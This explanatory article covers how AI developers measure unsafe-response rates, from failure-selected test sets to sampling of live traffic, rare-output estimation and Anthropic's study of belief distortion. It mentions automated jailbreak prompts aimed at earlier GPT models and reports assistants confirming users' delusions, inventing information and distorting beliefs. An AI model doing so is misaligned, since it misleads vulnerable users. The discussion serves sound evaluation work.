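OpenAI replaced its standard test with a harder one called Production Benchmarks. It built the new test around cases in which its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses". The conversations cover several languages and usually have many turns.

The name can be misleading, because production traffic means ordinary live use. In August 2025, OpenAI described the conversations as "representative of production data". OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) describes them much more clearly as "representative of challenging examples from production data".

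In October 2025, OpenAI published scores for the August and October versions of ChatGPT's default model. A score of 0.926 means that 92.6% of responses contained nothing that OpenAI's policies forbid. The table shows seven of the thirteen categories and the change in each one's share of unsafe responses, calculated from the scores.

| Category | August model | October model | Change in unsafe responses |
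|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 | −90% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 | −95% |
| Sexual content, exploitative | 0.785 | 0.910 | −58% |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 | 0.933 | −47% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 | −44% |
| Harassment, threatening | 0.653 | 0.706 | −15% |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 | +12% |

The two largest improvements are in mental health (conversations in which the user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania) and emotional reliance. OpenAI added both categories with this update and ran the August model on them only afterwards.

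The size of these improvements probably has two causes. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 clinicians to improve responses in these areas. It had also built the new sets around existing models' failures, and if many of those failures came from the August model or close relatives, almost any different model would have scored better. We can't tell from the scores how much each cause contributed. OpenAI's estimates for live use, a 65% reduction in undesired responses for mental health and about 80% for emotional reliance, suggest that much of the improvement was real.

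The August model gave unsafe responses in 73% of the selected mental health cases, which is high even for a selected set. In the worked example, the old model failed on only 23% of its own earlier failures when it ran again. The August model's failures must therefore have been fairly consistent. If the conversation histories already contained bad responses by older models, as OpenAI later described for its difficult tests, that could be part of the explanation.

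The size of the reduction also depends on the comparison model. Clinicians who reviewed challenging conversations found that the October model gave 39% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o about mental health and 42% fewer about emotional reliance. These reductions are much smaller than those in the table, but the older model, the graders and possibly the conversations were different.

OpenAI also warned with the October scores that such error rates don't represent average live use. It repeated the warning word for word in November 2025, in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* in April 2026, and in the GPT-6 Astra card in September 2026. In the November document, it also described these conversations as closer to a "worst case".

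Difficult test sets can also become too easy. In the GPT-5.5 card, three earlier models, from GPT-5.1 Thinking to GPT-5.4 Thinking, all score 1.000 on extremism, so that category could no longer show improvement. Harassment was still difficult, with scores rising from 0.706 for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 0.822 for GPT-5.5. When a developer replaces easy cases with ones that newer models failed, scores fall even though no model has become worse.

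### Errors that users flagged

OpenAI's factuality test with user-flagged conversations selects cases in two steps. An earlier model has to make an error, or appear to, and the user has to notice and report it. Roughly, the chance that a case enters the set is

probability of an error × probability that the user flags it

Errors that users can't recognise rarely enter the set. A user is likely to notice if the assistant gets their employer wrong, but may never discover that a plausible statement about a medicine is false. A model could therefore score better on this test without making fewer of the errors that are hardest to detect.

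OpenAI expects the error rates on these conversations to be "much higher than the true error rates in production". The test measures the share of responses that repeat the flagged error and the share that contain any factual error. Selection can distort the first measure more, because even the old model would often avoid an error it had made by chance if it were run again. The second is a better measure of the new model, although the conversations still come from areas where older models did badly. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially at settings where the models respond quickly and reason little.

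GPT-5.5's measured improvement also depends on whether claims or responses are counted. OpenAI reported that its claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained a factual error only 3% less often. Taken literally, the first figure means that at most about 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, since a higher share would exceed 100% after rising by 23%. OpenAI may instead mean that wrong claims became 23% less common.

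The two figures differ because GPT-5.5 made more claims per response. If GPT-5.4 made 20 independent claims per response and 5% were wrong, about 64% of its responses would contain an error. If GPT-5.5 made 25 claims per response and the share of wrong claims fell by 23%, to 3.85%, about 62% of its responses would still contain an error. Someone who needs every statement in a response to be right would notice little improvement.

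### Prompts that target earlier models

Jailbreak tests can favour new models in a similar way. For one of its tests, OpenAI had other language models write prompts to make past GPT models give unsafe help with biology, violence or cyberattacks. GPT-6 Astra refused more often than GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI calls this "expected" because the prompts were designed to jailbreak earlier models, and says the scores don't represent performance in live use.

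Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. This makes it less likely that GPT-6 Astra had simply learned to recognise one attacker's style. The comparison with older models may still be unfair, because the prompts may target those models' weaknesses. An attacker that adapts to each model separately, as in OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test, largely avoids this problem.

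### Research on tests built from models' failures

In 2021, language models were reaching human scores on many standard tests, and some researchers responded by keeping only the test examples that a chosen model got wrong. Bowman and Dahl objected that this encourages models that are "different without being better". A new model can rank first by making fewer errors than the chosen model or just by making different ones, because the test contains no examples of the new errors. They also pointed out that any imperfect model would look terrible on a test made entirely of its own errors.

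Their other objection was that selection removes tests of skills that the model used to select the cases has already mastered. If a safety test contains only complicated conversations about suicide because old models handled the simple ones well, it may not show whether a new model has become worse at the simple ones.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of using different models to select difficult examples. They used 18 language models and four tests of language understanding. For each model, they trained simple classifiers on its internal representations of the examples. They then removed the examples that most of these classifiers got right, and repeated the process until few more could be removed.

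The examples left after filtering were harder for nearly all of the models. On one test, most models scored 80–90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after the strongest model was used as the filter. Guessing would score about 33%. The ranking of the models also depended on which model was used as the filter. Almost every model ranked several places lower when it was used as the filter, and none ranked higher.

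Phang and colleagues found signs of the same bias in tests made of examples that people had written to fool a particular model. In two rounds of one such test, the writers' target, RoBERTa-Large, scored clearly worse than guessing, which mainly showed that the writers had succeeded in fooling it.

More recent tests often use several models for filtering. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, calculated how this affects the scores of those models. Suppose a test keeps a question only if fewer than half of a panel of models answer it correctly. One model's answer decides the outcome only when the others are about evenly split, and the test then keeps the question if the model gets it wrong and drops it if the model gets it right. A model's own answers in the filtering can therefore never raise its score, provided the test scores the same answers it used for filtering.

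The penalty was smaller with larger panels. With random panels of eight models, Li found that taking part lowered a model's score by about 4 percentage points on the coding test BigCodeBench and 6.5 on the exam questions of MMLU. The penalty was 0.4 points with 96 models on BigCodeBench and 1.0 with 64 on MMLU.

Li then scored the models on BigCodeBench tasks in a different format, using answers that had played no part in the selection. About a third of the penalty remained, so much of the original penalty came from the particular answers used to select the tasks, as regression to the mean would predict. The change of format could also have removed some of it. The remaining third shows that the models had lasting weaknesses on the selected tasks.

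Models related to the panel members can also be at a disadvantage. When four of the eight panel members came from one model family, non-voting models from that family scored 0.66 points lower, relative to similar outsiders, than they did with a more varied panel. This effect is small, but a developer that selects cases only from its own models' failures has a much less varied panel. Its difficult test set could therefore be harder for its own next model than for a competitor's, which makes the set a poor basis for comparing companies.

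Li's results for published tests are more reassuring. On three filtered coding tests, Li found no clear case of filtering reversing the order of two models. On the questions that the harder test MMLU-Pro kept from MMLU, many pairs did change order, but mostly among models that scored close to guessing or descended from Llama 2, the family with four of the eight votes on the filtering panel. Among models that scored clearly above guessing and either took part in the filtering or were unrelated to those that did, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, no more than on random sets of questions of the same size. MMLU-Pro's developers had also reviewed the questions after filtering, so Li could not attribute the remaining differences to the panel alone.

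### Ambiguous cases and grading mistakes

Choosing cases that a grader marked as failures also selects the grader's mistakes. Suppose a model gives 40 bad responses in 10,000, and a grader finds all of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of the good ones. The grader then flags about 90 responses, and a "difficult" set built from them would include about 50 that the model handled well, which is more than half.

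In the experiment by Broadwater and Broadwater, one of them graded 200 responses without seeing the automatic grades. Of the responses that the automatic grader had marked as failures, the human grader also judged 81% to be failures. At that rate, about a fifth of the responses in a test built from flagged responses would be included by mistake.

If a wrong flag was a fluke, it will probably disappear when the developer runs and grades the case again. But if the grader misapplies the policy, it will make the same mistake with every model. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hate in the Production Benchmarks, compared with 0.943 for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so its apparent error rate was more than twice as high. OpenAI traced the increase to requests to translate text with forbidden content, which don't violate its policies.

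People may also disagree about difficult cases. Phang and colleagues had labels from five people for each example in two of their tests. The stronger the model they used for filtering, the less these people agreed about the examples that remained. Some of the examples may have been mislabelled and others truly ambiguous. Adding more models to the panel would not solve this, because all of the models selected examples with low agreement. Clinicians often disagree about conversations about mental health, so a difficult set of these could easily contain many responses that experts would judge differently. Testers can have several experts check each case before it enters the set, then remove the disputed cases or report them separately.

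### Reducing the bias

Choosing cases with a panel of models from different companies makes a test less dependent on one model's weaknesses. Some dependence remains, so testers should name the panel's members and report their results separately from those of other models. They should also check whether the selection favors the panel. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a multi-turn test of medical safety in Japanese, keeps a harmful question only if models from at least two of five families refuse it. Models from those families may therefore look safer than others, and the study compares them with three models from outside the selection.

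Another remedy is to write new cases. If an old model fails when a user with an eating disorder asks about fasting, the developer can write new conversations about the same problem and run both the old and the new model on them. The old model's chance failures on the original cases then no longer count against it. The comparison still covers only subjects where the old model was weak, so it can miss weaknesses that only the new model has.

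Only a random sample can show what is happening in the rest of live use. Li gives a formula for tests that leave out whole cases:

overall difference = (1 − W) × difference on the included cases + W × difference on the excluded cases

Each difference is between two models' error rates, and W is the share of all cases that the test excludes. When W is close to 1, a small change in the error rate on the excluded cases can cancel a large change on the tested ones. In the worked example, suppose an update reduces the failure rate on the 100 weak spots from 30% to 10% but raises it on the other 9,900 cases from 0.1% to 0.3%. A test of the weak spots would correctly show a large improvement, but the overall error rate would still be about 0.4%.

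Developers can also combine the two approaches by including ordinary cases at a known rate. For example, a developer could test every conversation that a filter marks as risky and one in 100 of the rest, then count each tested conversation from the rest 100 times. This gives an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate, but an imprecise one if the ordinary cases contain few errors. The method doesn't work if some cases had no chance of being tested, because reweighting can't account for them.

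OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card includes both results from difficult tests and a separate estimate based on representative conversations. For harassment, the estimated error rate in live use was a few hundred times lower than the rate on the difficult tests.

### What a difficult set can still show

A difficult set works best for comparing two models that are both newer than the failures in it. Neither model is then at a disadvantage because its own failures were used as cases, although one may still be more similar to the model that produced them. If both are given the same test and scored by the same grader, a clear difference is good evidence that one handles these situations better.

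Selecting difficult cases usually favours newer models, so a fall in a newer model's score can be especially informative. In November 2025, GPT-5.1 Instant scored slightly worse than the October model on mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI reported both results and continued to investigate. Recent models had scored almost perfectly on the standard test, so it might not have shown such a small change.

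Difficult sets also help developers find out whether a failure is possible. If a model gives instructions for suicide in one of 500 selected conversations, the developer has an example to study and a reason to add safeguards, but can't infer from this result how often the failure happens in live use. If the model gives none, the developer knows only that the failure is probably rare in conversations like those selected.

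## Measuring error rates in live use

A developer measures how often its assistant makes errors in live use by grading a random sample of real responses and dividing the number of errors by the number of responses graded. Errors are so rare that a small fault in the sampling or grading can change the measured rate severalfold. The errors discussed in this section are mostly unsafe or undesired responses rather than factual mistakes.

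Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) describe the company's procedure in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They mainly wanted to predict error rates before a release, but they had to measure the live rates afterwards to check the predictions. They sample individual turns with their conversation histories, and software removes identifying information, including account identifiers. GPT-5 Thinking then grades the last response in each sample, with separate instructions for each category of misbehaviour. The results are rates of misbehaviour per 100,000 responses.

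The GPT-5.4 Thinking sample contained about 700,000 responses from the second and third weeks after release. The grader flagged 3.7 per 100,000 for self-harm, or about 26 responses. With so few flagged responses, the 95% interval from sampling error alone is roughly 2.4 to 5.4 per 100,000. This interval doesn't account for grading mistakes, and Williams and colleagues caution that their graders may be imperfect.

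### Whose conversations count

The sample includes only ChatGPT conversations that users let OpenAI use to improve its models. It excludes Temporary Chats, conversations by OpenAI employees and ChatGPT Enterprise customers, and use of the API or the coding assistant Codex. For technical reasons, it also excludes conversations with attached files.

These gaps could matter because people may well choose a temporary chat for the subjects that worry them most. If the excluded conversations made up 30% of use and had three times the error rate of the others, the overall rate would be 1.6 times the measured one. OpenAI's October 2025 post on sensitive conversations also gives figures for live use but doesn't specify which conversations they cover.

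Outsiders can rarely check such figures because only the developers have the conversations. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot programme that gave limited access to researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations with Claude. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and percentages. They were free to publish results that Anthropic might not like.

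This arrangement protects users, but grading errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well on it produced misleading categories for the Claude conversations. None of the three groups set out to measure an error rate.

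### OpenAI's October estimates

In the October post, OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT users show signs of three serious problems, and how much less often the assistant responded badly to them after its update. The table's last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Problem | Users in a given week | Messages | Fall in undesired responses | Highest possible rate after the fall, per 100,000 responses |
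|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 3.5 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 17.5 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% | 6 |

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 800 million weekly ChatGPT users that month. With 800 million users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people a week and 0.15% is about 1.2 million. The rows can't be added up because some users appear in more than one.

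The share of users is higher than the share of messages because one message is enough to count a user. If people with possible psychosis or mania send as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages shows signs of it. The two figures for suicide can't be compared this way because the share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

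The table can give only upper limits because OpenAI did not publish the rate of undesired responses before the update. About 50 in every 100,000 messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If every response to those messages had been undesired before the update, a 65% reduction would leave 17.5 undesired responses per 100,000 messages. OpenAI's figures are equally consistent with a starting rate of 1%, which would leave 0.175.

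Even the upper limits in the table hold only if OpenAI's system finds nearly all the relevant messages and if undesired responses follow only those messages. For emotional reliance, Williams and colleagues later measured a live rate of 32.1 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. This is more than all the messages OpenAI had counted for this problem in October. The model and probably the grader were different, but the comparison shows how much such estimates can depend on definitions. OpenAI warned that its estimates "may change materially" as its methods improve. The limit for psychosis and mania is the least certain, because the 65% fall applies to a wider range of mental health conversations.

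It is also unclear how much of the fall came from the new model, since OpenAI attributed the fall for self-harm partly to additional safeguards. Live rates can change even when the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that for the typical category, the error rate varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models, though OpenAI changed the models' instructions during those periods.

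### False alarms

OpenAI explains in a footnote that its system has to tolerate some false alarms to find a useful share of the unsafe conversations. OpenAI compares this with testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Suppose 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania. A grader catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of all other messages. In a million messages, the result would be:

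| | Signs present | No signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 998,900 | 998,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,090 flags are correct, or about 8%. A developer that reported the share of flagged messages as the error rate would publish 0.109%, almost eleven times the true rate.

A developer that knows how accurate its grader is can correct for this. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the grader flags, here 90%. Specificity is the share of other cases that it leaves unflagged, here 99.9%. The observed rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

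observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the formula gives (0.00109 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), which is about 0.0001, or the correct rate of 0.01%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model graders.

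For rare errors, the correction needs an extremely precise estimate of specificity. Suppose a grader wrongly flags ten of 10,000 messages that people have confirmed show no signs of psychosis or mania. Its false-alarm rate is about 0.1%, with a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%. Using the lower end of that interval makes the corrected rate almost seven times the true one, while using the upper end makes it negative. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the formula gives this meaningless negative result whenever the observed rate is lower than the assumed false-alarm rate.

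The correction also becomes unstable when the denominator is close to zero, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. When it is exactly zero, the grader flags good and bad responses equally often, so its flags contain no information about the true rate.

For rare errors, it is better to have people check the flagged messages. They could feasibly read all 1,090 and would find that 90 are true cases. Dividing 90 by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives the correct total of 100, and this doesn't require knowing the specificity. The sensitivity is still hard to measure, because the ten missed cases are among almost a million unflagged messages. A developer can test the grader on known cases instead, but those may be easier to recognise than the ones it misses in live use.

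Graders can miss most errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader that recognised only about a fifth of the defect patterns in AI agents handling transactions in live use. The grader reported no defects in one set of conversations, but a result of zero from such a grader is almost no evidence of the true rate. The paper calculates that if such a grader reported defects in 10% of cases, the true figure could be 29–56%. It offers this only as a rough illustration, because it measured sensitivity for defect patterns rather than single turns.

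Grading mistakes can also distort measured improvements. If a grader flags 100 responses before an update and 35 after it, errors appear to fall by 65%. But if 20 of the flags are false alarms each time, real errors fell from 80 to 15, or by 81%. The apparent fall can also be too large if the new model's errors are subtler and the grader misses more of them. Developers therefore need to check the grader again for each new model.

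A low false alarm rate per message can produce a much higher rate per user. If a grader wrongly flags 0.1% of messages, about 5% of people who send 50 messages in a week will have at least one wrongly flagged. OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% of weekly users is far below that, so its system must either produce many fewer false alarms or correct for them. The post doesn't report the system's sensitivity or specificity.

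### When the sample contains no errors

If a sample of n independent responses contains no errors, the true error rate may still be above zero, and the usual 95% upper bound on it is about 3/n. This is because a true rate of p produces no errors in n responses with probability (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p is 3/n.

If a developer finds no errors in 1,000 responses, the true error rate could still be as high as 300 per 100,000. To show that the rate is below 1 per 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 responses without an error, or about 600,000 if the grader catches only half of all errors. The developer would need even more if some responses came from the same conversation, because those responses are related.

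The bound is much weaker for rare situations. Of 700,000 randomly chosen messages, only about 350 would contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Even if the assistant responded well to all 350, it could still be failing in almost 1% of such cases.

New kinds of error are harder to find, because no grader checks for them yet. Williams and colleagues also searched GPT-5.4's live conversations for misbehaviour they hadn't anticipated, and found no new kinds. They assumed their search would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample of 700,000 responses. A kind with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would appear about 20 times in that sample, and would have only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They could easily have missed anything much rarer, and at a billion responses a day, even a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would mean 28,600 cases daily.

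### Sampling risky conversations more heavily

A developer can find more errors with the same amount of grading by sampling risky responses more heavily and reweighting the results, as in the earlier example of adding ordinary cases to a difficult test set. If the developer divides live use into groups, or strata, the estimate is:

overall error rate = Σ W(s) × (errors found in group s / responses graded in group s)

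W(s) is the group's share of all responses. Williams and colleagues suggest this method for future work on rare failures.

Suppose a filter marks 1% of responses as risky, and the error rate is 2% among these and 0.001% among the rest. The overall error rate is then about 21 per 100,000. A simple random sample of 20,000 responses would contain about four errors, and the 95% interval for the overall rate would run from about 5 to 51 per 100,000.

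If the developer instead grades 10,000 responses from each group, it will find about 200 errors in the risky group, which means risky responses contribute 20 errors per 100,000 to the overall rate, give or take three. It will probably find none in the other group, but the 3/n bound still allows up to 30 per 100,000. The overall rate could then be anywhere from about 17 to 50 per 100,000, so the upper limit has hardly changed.

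The method therefore measures known risks precisely but does little to rule out errors that the filter misses. To rule those out, the developer still has to grade many ordinary responses.

### Estimating behaviour too rare to sample

Some behaviour is too rare to measure with even a very large sample. If its probability is far below 1/n, a sample of n responses will nearly always contain no examples. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that such a sample can't distinguish a probability of one in ten billion from a probability ten billion times smaller.

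In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small test. For each message in the test, they estimate the probability that the model responds in a particular harmful way, even if it never does so during the test. They then predict the highest such probability in a much larger set of messages.

Let Q(n) be the probability that only one in n messages reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large n, it roughly follows this rule, where C and k are constants:

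−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

This means −log Q shrinks by the same factor whenever n grows tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous message in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. In base 10, −log Q has fallen from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by two thirds. Two more increases bring it to about 1.8 for the most dangerous message in 100,000, or a probability of about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 messages might well produce no harmful responses and still reveal this risk.

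Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with messages asking how to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they predicted the risk for 90,000 messages from 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but isn't the same as the probability of any harmful response. The method also assumes that future messages will be the same kind as those in the test.

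In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) calculate the probability of a harmful response to a given message more directly. They showed that checking only one response to each request can miss a lot of risk. Llama 3.1 8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they ran each one once, choosing the most probable next piece of text at every step. When they drew 10,000 random responses to each request, the model responded harmfully at least once to 74% of the requests.

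To avoid drawing so many responses, they alter the model's internal activity to create a less safe version. They draw responses from this version and count each harmful one with the weight:

probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

Suppose the unsafe version responds harmfully one time in ten and the original one time in 10,000. About 50 of 500 responses from the unsafe version will be harmful. If each has a weight of 0.001, the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. Statisticians call this importance sampling. With this method, Angell and colleagues used 10 to 20 times fewer responses than ordinary sampling and got about the same estimates.

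They also found that slight rewording could greatly change the risk. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful response, but the most dangerous of 25 rewordings raised that chance to 19%. A precise estimate for one message therefore doesn't show how a model will respond when real users word the request differently.

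The method needs access to the model's internal workings, which outsiders don't have for ChatGPT or Claude. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single messages. They propose a version for conversations that multiplies the weights of all the responses, so in long conversations a few heavily weighted cases could probably dominate the estimate.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that outsiders can use, because it requires only sending prompts and reading the responses. It can estimate the probability of rare behaviour, such as extremely long output, with as few as 200 evaluations. But software builds the prompts from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues stress that the results do not estimate how common the behaviour is in live use.

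These methods can estimate the probability of failure for a message, but to get a live error rate, a developer also needs to know how often users send messages like it.

### Anthropic's study of Claude conversations

To measure rare problems in live use, Sharma and McCain, who work at Anthropic, and two outside researchers studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In severe cases, the assistant might confirm a delusion or invent information, or the user might leave most moral judgments or personal decisions to it.

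A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious intent. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest on a scale from none to severe. It also wrote descriptions of the behaviour, which software grouped and summarised so the researchers could study patterns without reading individual users' conversations.

Anthropic gives these rates in its summary of the study:

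| What the conversation could distort | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The paper and the summary both put the rate of severe distortion of beliefs at 0.076%. The paper also describes severe forms as occurring in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. This is true of each form separately, but if they rarely overlap, about one conversation in 700 has at least one of them. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of moderate or severe cases, at about 8% in the paper and about 9.5% in the summary's chart.

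With so many conversations, chance adds little uncertainty. The 95% interval for severe distortion of beliefs is only about 0.072–0.080%, but it doesn't account for grading mistakes, which could matter much more. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the grader's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a moderate case rated as severe would count as within one level. If the grader rated one in ten moderate cases as severe, more than half of the severe cases it reported would actually be moderate.

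The screening could make the measured rates too low, because it missed slightly more than 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs of any of the problems studied. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as precise estimates.

The study mainly measures whether a conversation could mislead or disempower someone, which depends on the user as well as the assistant, so these also aren't error rates in the same sense as OpenAI's. In 0.048% of conversations, the grader found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief. Sharma and colleagues think this figure is probably too low, because people may act on a belief without returning to tell Claude. False alarms could still make it too high.

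The study also shows why developers can't rely on complaints. In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion were rated positively more often than average. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs also rated their conversations favourably.

Such cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but Claude didn't necessarily get worse. If it made fewer basic mistakes, for example, users would report fewer of them, and the remaining problems would make up a larger share of the ratings.

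### How much long conversations count

Williams and colleagues sample turns, while Sharma and colleagues sample whole conversations. This choice can greatly change how much of the sample comes from long conversations. Suppose that out of 100 conversations, ten have 50 turns each and 90 have two. The long conversations contain 500 of the 680 turns, so they would make up about 74% of a random sample of turns but only 10% of a random sample of conversations.

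If 0.1% of responses in the long conversations are errors and 0.01% in the short ones, the error rate in a random sample of responses is about 0.076%. A developer that picks conversations at random and grades one response from each would get an error rate of 0.019%. Both figures are correct, but the first describes the average response and the second gives every conversation equal weight.

The main results of the two studies don't include the lengths of ordinary conversations or error rates by length, but Sharma and colleagues give lengths for some groups of severe cases. Conversations in which Claude confirmed that someone was persecuting the user typically had at least 30 to 50 exchanges, and conversations in some other groups reached 200 or more. In most groups where the assistant could distort beliefs, the problem grew during the conversation, while for value judgments and actions it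 more often stayed about the same.

This suggests that long conversations deserve special attention, but measuring how much riskier they are would also require the lengths of conversations that went well.

A developer could measure how the live error rate changes with conversation length by grouping its sampled responses by the number of earlier turns, but it would need a very large sample. If 1% of responses come after the hundredth turn, a sample of 700,000 contains only 7,000 of them. At GPT-5.4's overall rate for self-harm, the expected number of errors among these would be about 0.26. Even if the rate were ten times as high in these responses, there would be a 7% chance of finding no errors.

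The developer would therefore have to sample late responses much more heavily and reweight them when calculating the overall rate. The result would show how often errors occur late in real conversations, but not whether conversation length causes them.

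## Comparing difficult test sets with live error rates

OpenAI has measured error rates on difficult test sets and in live use for several models. The ratio between the two rates varies, so a reader cannot estimate the live rate by dividing the test-set rate by a fixed number such as 300. Most of the errors in this section are unsafe responses.

Williams and colleagues compare test and live error rates for the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The test rates come from OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, the difficult conversations built around earlier models' failures. The live rates come from random samples of ChatGPT responses. The table shows the rates for GPT-5.4 and the ratios calculated from them.

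| Category | Errors on the difficult test | Live errors per 100,000 responses | Test rate / live rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | about 150 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | about 180 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | about 280 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | about 350 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,200 |
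| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

"Wrongdoing" here means help with illegal acts, and "violence" means graphic depictions of injury. Dividing every test rate by 300 would give 22 live errors per 100,000 for sexual content, a fifth of the true figure, and 56 for violence, four times the true figure. No divisor would give the correct live rate for non-violent wrongdoing or extremism, because GPT-5.4 made no errors in these categories on the test but made some in live use.

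The test still gives some information about live use, because categories with high error rates on the test tend to have high error rates in live use too (the rank correlation is about 0.8), although violence ranks second on the test and only fifth in live use.

The ratio also changes from model to model. For hate, it was about 1,000 for GPT-5 and about 120 for GPT-5.2. Someone who applied GPT-5's ratio to GPT-5.2 would have estimated a live rate of about 2 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 17.8.

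Part of this variation is due to chance, because some of the test sets appear to be small. The eight scores for violence in OpenAI's April and July 2026 system cards all match whole numbers of safe responses out of 65, so the set probably contains 65 conversations. GPT-5.4's failure rate of 16.9% would then be 11 failures, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 28%. With that uncertainty alone, the ratio could be anywhere from about 700 to 2,000.

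The live figures depend on the method too. In April, OpenAI estimated before release that about 56 in 100,000 GPT-5.5 responses would violate its harassment policy. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put the figure for the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 8.6 in 100,000, but found no significant difference in harassment between the two models. OpenAI had changed its estimation procedure and merged its hate and harassment tests, so most of the sixfold fall probably comes from these changes in measurement.

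### Three parts of the gap

The gap between the test and live error rates has three possible causes. Most live messages have nothing to do with the sensitive subject, the test cases are harder than typical messages about it, and live use may have safeguards that the test leaves out.

If errors happen only in a certain kind of situation, then:

live rate = prevalence of the situation × failure rate within it

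The ratio between the test rate and the live rate is therefore:

test rate / live rate = (1 / prevalence) × (test rate / failure rate within the situation)

The first factor measures how rare the situation is, and the second measures how much harder the test cases are than typical ones. OpenAI has not published how many messages could lead to harassment, so the table shows three possible values, all consistent with GPT-5.4's test rate of 21.0% and live rate of 63.4 per 100,000.

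| Messages that could lead to harassment | Failure rate within them | Factor from rarity | Factor from harder cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 21% | 330 | 1 |
| 1% | 6.3% | 100 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 0.63% | 10 | 33 |

In the first row, the test cases are no harder than ordinary ones, and the whole gap comes from the rarity of the subject. In the last row, the test overstates the failure rate 33-fold. The difference matters to a user who often raises the subject, because the model fails such users in 21% of cases in the first row and in less than 1% in the last. We can't tell from the two published rates which row is closest to the truth.

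Some of the differences between categories probably arise because some kinds of request are rarer than others. OpenAI later renamed the violence category "gore" and described its policy as narrow, saying it doesn't cover violent role play or help with violent acts. If few users ask for gore, even a model that often fails on such requests would have a low live error rate. Requests for sexual content are presumably much more common.

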